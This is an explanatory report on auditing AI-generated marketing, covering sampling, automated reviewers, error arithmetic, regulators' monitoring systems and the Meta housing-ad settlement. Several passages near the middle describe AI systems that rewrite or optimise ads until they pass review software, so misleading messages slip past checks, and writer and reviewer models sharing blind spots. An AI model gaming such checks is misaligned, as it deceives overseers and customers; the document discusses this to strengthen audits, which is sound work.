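Even under that regulation, the platform selects and hires its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, to test how much such an arrangement matters (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit.

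For half the plants in the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Marketing auditors may also have more room to favour a client than the auditors in Gujarat had, because it is harder to agree on whether an offer exploited someone than on whether an email contains a false price.

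To draw a sample that others can trust, the company locks the list of messages before the auditor generates the random numbers. The auditor keeps those numbers so that anyone can repeat the selection. The list, or *sampling frame*, should come from the delivery system rather than the archive of texts. According to the PCAOB's standard, an auditor cannot discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

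A sample from the delivery log will include some messages whose text is missing. Under the PCAOB's rule for tests of a company's controls, an item the auditor cannot check should ordinarily count as a failure. If the auditor draws 2,000 messages, finds 1,988 acceptable and cannot obtain the other 12, the failure rate is 0.6%. Leaving out those 12 would have produced a sample with no failures and an upper limit of 0.15%.

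## Can software review every message?

Software can check all 10 million messages in the betting company's log. But when harmful messages are rare, even an accurate automated reviewer raises far more false alarms than true ones, and its output doesn't show how many harmful messages it missed. It can stop many bad messages and help people decide where to look, but someone still has to read a sample to find out how well it works.

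### Rules, classifiers and language models

The simplest automated reviewer is a set of fixed rules. The betting company could block every email that contains "risk-free" or lacks the offer's end date. Rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why a message failed. But a rule against "risk-free" would allow "you can't lose" and block the fair warning "no bet is risk-free".

A *classifier* is a model trained on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It estimates how likely a new message is to break a policy, so it can catch wording that nobody thought to list. But people have to label new examples whenever the policy changes. Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, report that this approach often struggled to keep up with new ads and policies at Google. Instead, they wrote a plain description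 of a forbidden kind of image and had software measure how closely each ad matched it.

A language model can check each message against the policy itself. The company gives it the rules, some past decisions and the message, and asks whether the message complies and why. This may catch an implied promise such as "Friday could be the night your luck turns", which contains no forbidden word. It costs more per message than the other two methods and still has trouble with some material. *BLM-Guard* (2026), which proposes a reviewer for short video ads, says both fixed rules and general-purpose models adapt poorly to policy changes and fail to connect a video's pictures with its words.

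A company can save money by using these reviewers in sequence. Rules check every message, a classifier scores the ones the rules don't block, a language model examines the doubtful cases, and people decide the hardest ones. But if an early stage clears a harmful message for sending, the later stages never see it. The early stages should therefore flag a message when in doubt, even if that means more false alarms.

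Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) used an age-prediction model to look for gambling and alcohol ads that featured people under 25. The model flagged anyone who might be under 30, and experts judged the flagged ads. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) reports that, of 4,841 ads with faces, 1.7% were clear breaches and 7.8% were possible ones.

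### How Google reviews ads

Google reviews every ad before the public can see it, according to Luo and colleagues. In 2024 language models were too slow and expensive to run on all of them. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, got round this in four steps:

1. Simple rules pick out the ads worth checking and remove duplicates.
2. Software groups similar ads into clusters and chooses one ad to represent each cluster.
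3. A language model reviews only the representatives.
4. The software applies each decision to the rest of the cluster.

This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and caught twice the share of bad ads as an older model that didn't use a language model. At that rate, the betting company would need fewer than 10,000 reviews for its 10 million messages.

The method assumes that similar ads deserve the same decision, which is risky in an AI-run campaign. If two emails are identical except that one omits the terms of the offer, they would probably end up in the same cluster, and the language model might review only the complete one. A company that clusters its variants should therefore run its fixed rules on every variant first.

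Google now uses its Gemini models for much of this work. *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* explains that the models analyse the age and behaviour of the advertiser's account and patterns across its campaigns, as well as the ad itself. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new responsive search ads, which automatically combine an advertiser's headlines and descriptions, as soon as advertisers submitted them. Staff handle the more complex cases. Google also reports 80% fewer wrongful suspensions of advertisers than the year before.

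Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts more than 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed and another 4.8 billion restricted. It also states that Google blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran. Elsewhere, the report explains that this percentage is a share of the 8.3 billion ads Google caught, so it does not measure sensitivity, which is the share of all violating ads that Google caught. The total excludes ads that Google missed, so the percentage would be the same whether it had missed a thousand or a billion. To estimate how many it missed, Google would have to check a random sample of the ads it allowed to run.

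### What 89.57% agreement leaves out

Amazon researchers have published enough detail for outsiders to check a similar claim. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude write 12 search ad headlines and three descriptions for each of 10,000 keywords. Human reviewers accepted or rejected each of the 150,000 texts.

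The researchers then tested an automated reviewer called AutoEval on the same texts. It first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on the words "sale" and "discounts". A language model then scores each text from 0 to 5 for relevance and, separately, for whether it is general enough to suit the search. AutoEval rejects any text that scores below a threshold.

AutoEval agreed with the human reviewers on 89.57% of the texts. Converted into numbers of texts, the published percentages are as follows:

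| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEval accepted | 132,465 | 2,295 |
| AutoEval rejected | 13,350 | 1,890 |

Because people rejected 2.79% of the texts, a program that accepted everything would have matched their decisions 97.21% of the time. AutoEval missed 55% of the texts that people rejected, and about seven in eight of the texts it rejected were ones that people had accepted. With the strictest thresholds that Liu and colleagues tried, it missed 35% of the texts that people rejected, but it also rejected more than a third of those they had accepted.

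That may still be worthwhile for Amazon, because AutoEval cost 200 times less than human review and was 42 times faster, and losing a good headline hardly matters if the generator can write another. But the 89.57% figure doesn't measure how many bad ads it catches.

The human reviewers were unreliable too. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, 29% of the rejections and 3% of the acceptances were mistakes. The mistaken acceptances are the bigger problem because the reviewers had accepted nearly 146,000 texts. If the sample was representative, they missed about 4,400 bad texts and caught only about 3,000, so some of AutoEval's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

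The study also tested for poor advertising more than for harm. Nearly half of the human rejections were for irrelevance. In an early version, for example, the keyword "Stanley Cup" produced ads about ice hockey instead of a brand of drinking cup. Another 14% of rejections were for exaggerated claims, and the reviewers found no safety problems. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether AutoEval would catch an offer that exploits a problem gambler. Newer language models would probably score better, but a company would still need reliable human labels to confirm that.

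### 100,890 alarms for 900 harmful messages

Serious breaches can be much rarer than Amazon's poor headlines. After the ASA ruled against airlines in 2023 over claims such as "eco-friendly", it monitored about 140,000 ads and found five that clearly broke the rules, according to an ASA briefing note.

Return to the betting company's 10 million messages, and assume that 1,000 of them are bad. The automated reviewer has a *sensitivity* of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the bad messages. Its *specificity* is 99%, which means that it passes 99% of the acceptable ones. It then produces:

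- 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 bad messages flagged, with 100 missed
- 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 acceptable messages flagged
- 100,890 flagged messages in total.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged messages is bad. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person nearly ten months. A perfect sensitivity would add only 100 messages to the pile, so the workload depends almost entirely on specificity:

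| Specificity | False alarms | Share of flagged messages that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 47% |

Even in the first row, flagging makes examples of bad messages much easier to find. A reviewer would find one in every 112 flagged messages, compared with one in every 10,000 messages read at random.

A second reviewer can further reduce the number of messages a person has to read. If a language model with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity checked the 100,890 messages, it would flag 855 bad ones and about 1,000 acceptable ones, which a person could read in less than a week. Together, the two reviewers would miss 145 bad messages, compared with 100 for the first reviewer alone. This assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true.

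The company could also skip the reading and block every message the first reviewer flags. It would lose about 1% of its marketing and stop 90% of the bad messages. A false alarm matters much less when a customer misses one free-bet email than when Google suspends an honest advertiser's account, so a firm that controls its own sending can block messages on weak suspicion. Somebody still has to look at a sample of the blocked messages, or the company won't learn what its generator is doing wrong.

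### Estimating prevalence from an imperfect reviewer

In the example, the reviewer flags 1.0089% of messages, which is about 100 times the true prevalence of 0.01%. Doctors face the same problem with screening tests, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it. Let P be the true prevalence, F the share of messages flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged messages consist of the bad ones that the reviewer catches and the acceptable ones that it flags by mistake:

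F = P × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for P gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*:

P = (F + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With the betting company's figures, this is (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.000089 ÷ 0.89. The result is 0.0001, which is the correct prevalence of 0.01%.

But it does so only because the example supplies the exact specificity. An auditor has to estimate it, and a mistake of 0.1 percentage points is ten times as large as the prevalence:

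| Specificity the auditor assumes | Estimated number of bad messages |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | About −10,200, which is impossible |
| 99.0% (correct) | 1,000 |
| 99.1% | About 12,200 |

Labelling more messages won't solve this. People would have to label about 38,000 acceptable messages to measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points, and about 15 million to measure it to within 0.005 points, which is half the prevalence. The campaign contains fewer than 15 million messages.

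The correction works well for common faults. If 5% of messages were bad, the same mistake about specificity would move the estimate by only about 0.1 points. For rare faults, stratified sampling, which samples flagged and unflagged messages separately, works better because it requires no figure for specificity, although the margin of error is still wide.

### The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system

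The ASA uses automated review to look for breaches across British online advertising. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects ads from social media, search engines and websites, and AI models pick out those that concern a particular topic or may break a rule. Each week experts receive a list of the flagged ads, with an explanation of each possible problem, and decide what to do. Their findings go back into the system, according to the *Annual Report 2025* published by the ASA and the committees that write the advertising codes.

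The system processed 28 million ads in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025. According to the ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives*, this work led to 68 of the 298 rulings that the ASA published after formal investigations in 2025. In June 2026, the ASA ruled on environmental claims by Uniqlo, Calvin Klein and Adidas that the system had identified (Peters & Peters' *ASA’s AI system identifies further breaches of CAP Code* (2026)).

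All of the ASA's work led to 22,383 ads being amended or removed in 2025, 34% fewer than in 2024, although the system processed twice as many ads as it had the year before. The number of ads scanned is therefore a poor guide to how much the regulator achieves.

Two of the ASA's studies are more informative because they include error rates. For its *Pulse Report* (2025), a language model assessed nearly 6,000 alcohol-related ads. The ASA gave the model the alcohol rules, earlier rulings and the principles that its experts apply. Experts agreed that about 40% of the ads the model flagged might break the rules. The ASA also checked a sample of the ads the model had passed, and estimated that the model had found about 65% of all the problem ads.

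The model did well on definite rules. For example, it flagged a drink described as "Gentle on the Waistline" as making a forbidden health claim, and the experts agreed. It had more difficulty with rules that require judgement, such as the one against implying that alcohol brings social success. About 48% of the ads for alcohol-free drinks had possible problems, nearly always because they did not state the alcohol content clearly. A much simpler program could probably find many of these problems.

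The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2026) covers 7.7 million ads from Google and website banners. A classifier removed ads with no environmental theme, and a language model looked for environmental claims in the rest. A further step sorted the claims into absolute ones ("eco-friendly") and comparative ones ("greener"). The ASA refined the model's instructions on 448 human-labelled ads, then measured its accuracy on a separate labelled set.

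The system flagged 61,000 ads, of which about 87% contained an environmental claim, and it found about 63% of all ads with such claims. Multiplying 61,000 by 0.87 and dividing by 0.63 gives a corrected total of about 84,000 ads with environmental claims, or 1.1% of all the ads. The system found 93% of the ads containing "plastic free", so most of the ads it missed used vaguer wording.

The software in 2026 had an easier task than the alcohol model. It only had to find environmental claims, whereas the alcohol model had to judge whether ads broke the rules, so its higher accuracy does not show that AI review had improved. The ASA's *Snapshot report*, a smaller study, found environmental claims in 319 of 362,000 ads from travel agents and found 67% of those 319 likely to break the rules.

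The 2026 study also left out social media. In 2025 Google and Meta promised the ASA better access to ad libraries. But the betting company's emails to its customers aren't in any public library, so the company would have to run a system like this itself.

### When the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot

One AI model can both write ads and check them. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a model that finds faults in ads, explains them and repairs the ads, in what the paper calls a "closed loop". Advertisers get their ads approved faster this way, but the model will neither flag nor repair a misleading claim that it doesn't recognise as misleading.

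Using two models helps only if they make different mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, two models that each miss 10% of bad messages would together miss 1%, or 10 of the betting company's 1,000 bad messages. If both missed the same messages, they would still miss 100. A model from another supplier may be a better check than a second copy of the generator, but suppliers train their models on much of the same public text.

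The company can test this by giving both reviewers 200 messages that people have judged to be bad. If each reviewer misses 20, and their errors are unrelated, they should miss about two of the same messages. If they miss 15 of the same messages, the second reviewer adds very little. Fixed rules are also worth keeping, because a program that compares an offer with the price list seldom makes the same mistakes as a language model.

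Review software's blind spots become more dangerous when another system optimises messages to pass its checks. *R^3* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the text of rejected video ads until it complies, on an advertising platform that rejects millions of ads a day. The system is trained to preserve the advertiser's meaning as well as to obey the rules, because simpler versions changed the ads too much. If the original meaning was misleading, a rewrite that preserves it may pass review and still mislead the customer.

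The same thing can happen without a rewriting tool. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 variants, ten of them misleading, and the review software catches nine. If the one it misses sells best, the optimiser may show it to half the customers. An auditor counting variants would then measure the software's sensitivity at 90%, even though half of the messages sent were misleading. A company should therefore have a person check its most successful variants, even those the software passed with high confidence.

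It should also test the whole chain with planted messages. Staff write 200 messages that break the rules, mix them in with the real drafts and make sure none can reach a customer. If the reviewer catches 180, its sensitivity for messages of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%. Each test should use new examples and be kept secret from the campaign team. Planted messages can reveal only the kinds of fault the staff thought of, so they do not replace a random sample of real messages.

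### When the policy changes

Google updated its ad policies 35 times in 2025. After such a change, staff can edit the instructions of a language model that reviews messages in minutes, whereas a classifier may need new labels and new training. But the edit also changes the model's sensitivity and specificity, and nobody has measured the new values yet. If the number of flagged messages doubles the next day, the cause may be the edit rather than a worse campaign.

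Liu and colleagues propose having software choose a small, varied set of ads for people to review each day, such as those for 1,000 out of 20 million keywords. A more advanced language model then compares the human decisions with AutoEval's and suggests changes to AutoEval's instructions. In a simulation with old labels, the suggestions were useful, but the model was poor at setting the thresholds for rejection. AutoEval was correct about 52% of the time with the model's thresholds, compared with 67% to 71% with thresholds chosen by experts. The researchers therefore have an expert approve the final version after it is tested on labels that people have checked for mistakes.

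*ARGUS* (2026) presents a system of several AI agents for policies that keep changing, and reports that it adapts to new policies better than earlier methods. The paper still calls for human oversight. The betting company should repeat the human-labelled test after every change to the policy or the reviewer, and run the old and new versions side by side on the same messages. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the campaign or from how it is measured.

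### Harms outside the text

In October 2026 the ASA ruled that a paid search ad for betting sites was irresponsibly targeted because it appeared when someone searched for "self exclusion bookies" (Tupikova, 2026, *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Optival Self-Exclusion Search Ad*). No automated reviewer could have found this problem from the words of the ad alone.

Software can use information beyond a message's text when reviewing it. Google blocked or removed more than 755 million ads in 2025 for breaking its rules on personalisation. The betting company could give its reviewer the customer's recent losses, any request for self-exclusion and the last 30 messages sent to them. Liu and colleagues similarly gave AutoEval product information as well as the search term, which cut its wrongful rejections from 35% of all texts to 19%.

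People would still have to label examples so that the company could measure the reviewer's accuracy, and labelling these messages is harder than judging a headline. Two experts may well disagree about whether a third offer in one evening exploits a customer who has just lost £400. A reviewer that checks one customer's messages at a time would also pass both of the lender's emails described earlier, because the unequal interest rates show only when someone compares the two.

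## How can an audit detect discriminatory or predatory targeting?

An auditor has to compare what different customers received, because a message can be faultless even when its recipients were chosen unfairly. A firm can test its own system with invented customers. Outside researchers usually lack that access, but they can buy ads, open test accounts, or ask real users for copies of the ads they saw.

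### Matched-profile tests

A *matched-profile test* runs a system on customer profiles that differ in one trait and compares the messages it produces. Suppose an online electronics shop uses software that offers each customer either a 10% discount or store credit at 29.9% interest. One invented customer is 41, bought a phone in March and looked at laptops last week. A second has the same age and history but has also missed two instalments on the phone. If the first gets the discount and the second gets the credit, the software may be steering people who struggle with debt towards more borrowing.

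A single pair proves little, so the auditor might first try 500 pairs of identical profiles and find that the two copies get different offers in 60 of them. That is the system's ordinary randomness. The auditor then takes 500 profiles modelled on real customers, copies each one and adds two missed instalments to the copy. Suppose the results are:

- in 400 pairs, both versions get the same offer
- in 70 pairs, only the version with missed instalments gets the credit
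- in 30 pairs, only the version without them gets the credit.

If the missed instalments made no difference, each of the 100 unequal pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as lopsided as 70 to 30 would then occur less than once in 10,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation (this is McNemar's test). The missed instalments raised the share of customers offered credit by (70 − 30) ÷ 500, or 8 percentage points, give or take about 4.

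The same procedure works for age if the copied profile lists the customer as 72 instead of 41. If both profiles get the same offer but one message sounds more urgent, people who don't know which profile each message was written for can grade the messages for pressure.

A statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter. If a campaign sent credit offers to 10.1% of 5 million older customers and 10.0% of 5 million younger ones, chance would almost never produce the difference, but few people would call it discrimination. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap counts. An auditor who tests 20 traits at the usual 5% significance level should also expect one false alarm even if the system is fair. Weak preferences take many more pairs to detect. If the unequal pairs split 55 to 45 on average, the auditor would need about 3,900 pairs in all for an 80% chance of detecting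 the preference.

The test measures only whether changing one field changes the offer, but it does so precisely. Real 72-year-old customers also differ from 41-year-olds in their first names, their purchases and the times they read email. Software that ignores the age field but relies on those details would make the same offer to test profiles that differ only in age, but treat real older customers worse. The auditor can change those details too, but then can't tell which one changed the offer.

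### Delivery audits with paired ads

An outsider cannot feed invented profiles into Meta's advertising software, but anyone can buy ads from Meta. An auditor can therefore run a *delivery audit*, which tests who actually sees an ad rather than whom the advertiser asked to reach. The usual method is to run two ads at the same time with the same audience, budget and settings, so that competition from other advertisers and differences in how long men and women spend online affect both ads alike. If one ad still reaches far more men than the other, the platform's software must have responded to something in the ads.

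Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their co-authors with developing this method in 2019. Ali's team ran Facebook ads for lumber jobs and supermarket cashier jobs with the same target audience. The lumber ads reached an audience that was about 90% male, while the cashier ads reached one that was about 85% female.

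A gender gap in who sees a job ad might reflect differences in qualifications. To rule this out, Basileal Imana and two co-authors in 2021 paired ads for jobs that required the same qualifications but were at companies with different gender balances, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. One company's workforce was mostly male and the other's mostly female. Facebook's ad delivery was skewed in the same direction as the workforces, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

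Race is harder to study because Meta does not report it to advertisers. Researchers infer it using public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They can upload a list of Black voters from one set of areas and white voters from another, so that Meta's report on where viewers live also indicates their race.

Paired ads cost little, and each one in the 2025 study ran for a day on $20. But they show only how the platform treats the auditor's own ads, and an outsider cannot use them to audit a betting company's emails.

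*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) instead examined real campaigns, collecting more than 110,000 ads that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram in 25 EU countries before the 2024 European election. The study focused on ads that did not target either sex. In Sweden, men made up 71% of the views of far-right parties' ads, and women made up 56% of the views of far-left parties' ads.

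The researchers then used a regression to estimate the link between party type and the gender gap in views, holding constant the ads' text and pictures, timing, competition, age targeting and country. Men's share of views minus women's share was still 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for others. The paper's abstract calls this a 6-point higher male share, but the male share itself rises by only about 3 points, for example from 53% to 56%, because every point that men gain is a point that women lose.

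This is weaker evidence about Meta's software than a paired test, because populist parties differ from other parties in ways that no regression fully captures. For instance, a party that uploaded a list of its mostly male supporters could cause a similar skew even if the delivery algorithm contributed nothing. The study's advantage is that it covers ads voters actually saw, with more than 7 billion impressions.

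### Test accounts run by AI agents

Neither kind of delivery audit follows one user over time. To do this, researchers open their own accounts, known as *sock puppets*, and record what a platform shows those accounts. Most earlier sock puppets followed a fixed script, so they didn't behave like people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had language models run the accounts.

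Researchers created 14 personas from census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts on the social network X. For 24 days after the US election of November 2024, the agents running the accounts read posts and decided whether to like them, follow their authors, read the replies or move on. All 80 accounts of a persona had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly assigned some of them a different age, sex or location from the rest. This separated who a user appears to be from how the user behaves, which go together in real people.

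Let π stand for the persona's way of behaving, s₁ and s₀ for two versions of the visible trait, and Y for the result of interest, such as the share of posts that are toxic. The effect of the trait is

E(Y | s₁, π) − E(Y | s₀, π)

where E means the average over many accounts. If the accounts labelled 25 years old saw 9% toxic posts and otherwise identical accounts labelled 55 saw 6%, the effect would be 3 points.

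Averaged over all 14 personas, changing the trait mostly had no detectable effect. It sometimes did for individual personas, and the same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another. An auditor who looked only at averages would have missed these differences. But the number of statistically significant effects was only about twice what chance would produce, so perhaps half are false alarms. A separate test of all the personas together still makes it unlikely that the trait affected them all equally.

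The experiment covered ordinary posts on X, not ads, but agents could collect marketing in the same way by shopping on a website, signing up for its emails and questioning its chatbot. The method would suit a shoe shop better than a casino or a lender. Betting companies check customers' identities, and an agent can't convincingly imitate a customer who loses a month's wages unless the auditor covers the losses. With the company's consent, its staff could create test accounts with invented deposits, and an outside auditor could choose what those accounts do.

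### Ads donated by users

Ad donation uses real people instead of invented ones. Volunteers install a browser extension that copies the ads they see, and answer questions about themselves. The Australian Ad Observatory has collected Facebook ads this way. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) used more than 435,000 ad impressions from 891 of the Observatory's volunteers to find out how much a person's ads reveal about them.

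In one study, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad a person was shown, then guessed the person's characteristics from those descriptions alone. It inferred party preference, employment status and education more accurately than guesses based on census figures, and did as well as human judges or better, at 1/223 of the cost. Even the 3 to 50 ads from a single browsing session were often enough for useful guesses.

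The study found that the ads people received varied with their politics, jobs and schooling, even though Meta had removed the options for targeting political beliefs and other sensitive categories in 2022. It does not show whether advertisers, Meta's software or the users' own habits caused the variation, or that any of the ads did harm.

It also shows that donated ads are sensitive even after a researcher deletes the volunteer's name, because a month of ads may still be a good record of that person's politics. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious browser extension, disguised as, say, a coupon finder, could build such profiles without the user's knowledge.

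People who volunteer to donate the ads they see are seldom typical, and a browser extension cannot copy ads from Facebook's phone app. A volunteer group will also include few people affected by a rare harm. If 0.5% of people have a gambling problem, a group of 891 would include four or five of them. Recruiting through gambling charities would give researchers more cases but would not show how common the harm is. Donated ads also leave out the offers that volunteers never saw, although a large enough group would reveal whether men saw a loan offer that women did not.

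### The US settlement with Meta over housing ads

The leading case of a regulator auditing who received ads, rather than what the ads said, began in August 2018 with a complaint against Facebook. An official of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) alleged that the company's targeting options and delivery software violated the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination by race, sex, religion and other traits. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled at the same time.

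In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to change how it delivered housing ads and to stop offering a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. Tighter limits on advertisers' choices would not have been enough. Meta already barred advertisers from targeting certain ads by sex, age or postcode, but Meta (2023) acknowledged that users' interests and activity could still affect which groups saw those ads.

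Its remedy was the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS). For each housing ad, the VRS starts from the *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads in that time count for more. Once the housing ad is running, the VRS compares each group's share of this baseline with its share of the ad's impressions. If a group's share of impressions is too low, the VRS raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users to correct it. The part that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of each user and does not receive the user's sex or race.

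The *variance* is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half women and half men, and women receive 62% of the impressions, each group's share differs from its baseline by 12 points and the variance is 12%. To match the baseline, 12% of all impressions would have to move from women to men.

The parties gave the judge their numerical targets in a January 2023 letter, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023). Each target was a minimum share of housing ads whose variance had to stay within 10% or 5%, and the targets rose in three steps during 2023. The last column of the table gives the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer.

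| Ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target, April 2023 | Final target, December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. But a 10% variance is a generous limit for a small group. If an ad's eligible audience were 15% Black and 55% white, the ad would still pass with only 5% of its impressions going to Black users and 65% to white users, which would cut Black users' share by two-thirds.

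### What the outside reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented. Neither side could propose a firm it had already hired or consulted on the case. This arrangement was better than the one in Gujarat, where the plants chose their own auditors, but Meta still paid the firm that reviewed it.

Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the number of impressions per group for each housing ad. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and compared the results with Meta's report. In the mid-2024 review the two sets of figures matched exactly, which shows that Meta's arithmetic was right. The match is much weaker evidence that the counts themselves were accurate, because Guidehouse received no data on individual users and, as Imana and colleagues point out, ran no test ads.

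Guidehouse built an artificial data set to examine the method. It found that Meta sampled users without bias, and although the results were sensitive to how Meta estimated race, it judged Meta's choices reasonable. Some of the samples were also too small, but not by enough to change the verdict. A more demanding review would have been possible, because the settlement let the reviewer ask for more information and allowed the matter to be taken to court if Meta refused.

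### What independent researchers found

Imana and colleagues first examined the terms of the settlement. Because the targets are based on impressions rather than people, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore have met the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers do not claim that it did.

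Next they tested the VRS with 36 pairs of real ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. Each pair was two copies of the same ad, one declared as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and one not. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was already below 5% for most ads without the VRS.

These results are good evidence that the VRS makes the audiences of very different ads more alike, but weaker evidence that the resulting mix was the right one. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads with the VRS on. Those audiences were bound to be close to their own average.

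On average, an ad with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care ad, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Lawyers and philosophers call this *levelling down*, making treatment more equal by giving the better-off group less without giving the other group more. If this happened to an ad for a rental flat, fewer people of every race would learn about the flat. Guidehouse received no information on costs, so it could not have noticed this. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget instead, which reached more people in all groups than the VRS did and cost advertisers less.

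Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets, but the effect there was much smaller. Without the VRS, 60% to 65% of those who saw the hair-care ad were Black. Declaring it as a housing ad lowered this to 43% or 44%, close to the estimated baseline, but declaring it as a job or credit ad lowered it only to between 55% and 60%. This suggests that Meta corrected most where it was under court oversight, but the comparison rests on one ad and three audiences, so it needs repeating.

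### Whether the oversight ended

When the parties agreed on the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that court oversight would last through 27 June 2026. The oversight has probably ended, since neither side appears to have announced an extension. The public record had become thin long before then. The department's online summary of the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024. The four-monthly schedule called for about five more by June 2026.

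Meta still had special rules for housing ads in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas's (2026) record of changes to Meta's help page. The record does not show whether the VRS is still running or how well it works. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired tests, which need no permission from Meta or a court.

The law behind the case has also become less certain. Audits of delivery matter most under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, which can make a practice unlawful because of its unjustified effect on a group, even if nobody intended it. HUD had warned in guidance on digital ads that AI targeting could unlawfully exclude people without any intent to discriminate, as NAHRO's *HUD Withdraws Eight Fair Housing Notices* explains. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that HUD withdrew this guidance effective September 2025.

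In January 2026 HUD also proposed to rescind its disparate-impact rules and leave questions of disparate-impact liability to the courts, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objected that this would remove established legal tests and a source of public guidance. The federal consumer finance regulator has issued a final rule removing disparate impact from its regulation on equal access to credit, as Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition* reports.

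The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and HUD cannot overturn that ruling by withdrawing rules. But private claimants would then have to do more of the enforcement, and they rarely have delivery data.

### The need for sensitive data

To measure whether a campaign treats ethnic groups equally, an auditor must know or estimate who belongs to which group. According to Guidehouse, Meta's user database contains no information on race. For the VRS, Meta therefore estimated race from surnames and postal areas, using a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person with that name is four times as likely as a white one to live in a particular area. Someone with that surname in that area then has an 80% chance of being Black.

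Meta assigned users to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it reached 50%, which means many of its assignments must have been wrong. Such errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are white, and a fifth of those labelled white are Black, a true gap of 10 percentage points in who sees an ad will appear as 6. Meta also added random noise to the totals so that nobody could work out an individual's race from them, which makes the measurement less exact.

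A firm could instead ask customers their ethnicity. The electronics shop might invite 5,000 randomly chosen customers to tell an outside body, which would match the answers to the message log and report only totals to the shop. If 1,000 replied and 100 of them belonged to a minority group, the shop could estimate a 20% rate of credit offers in that group only to within about 8 percentage points either way, so it would detect a very large gap between groups but miss a moderate one. People who distrust the shop might also be less likely to reply.

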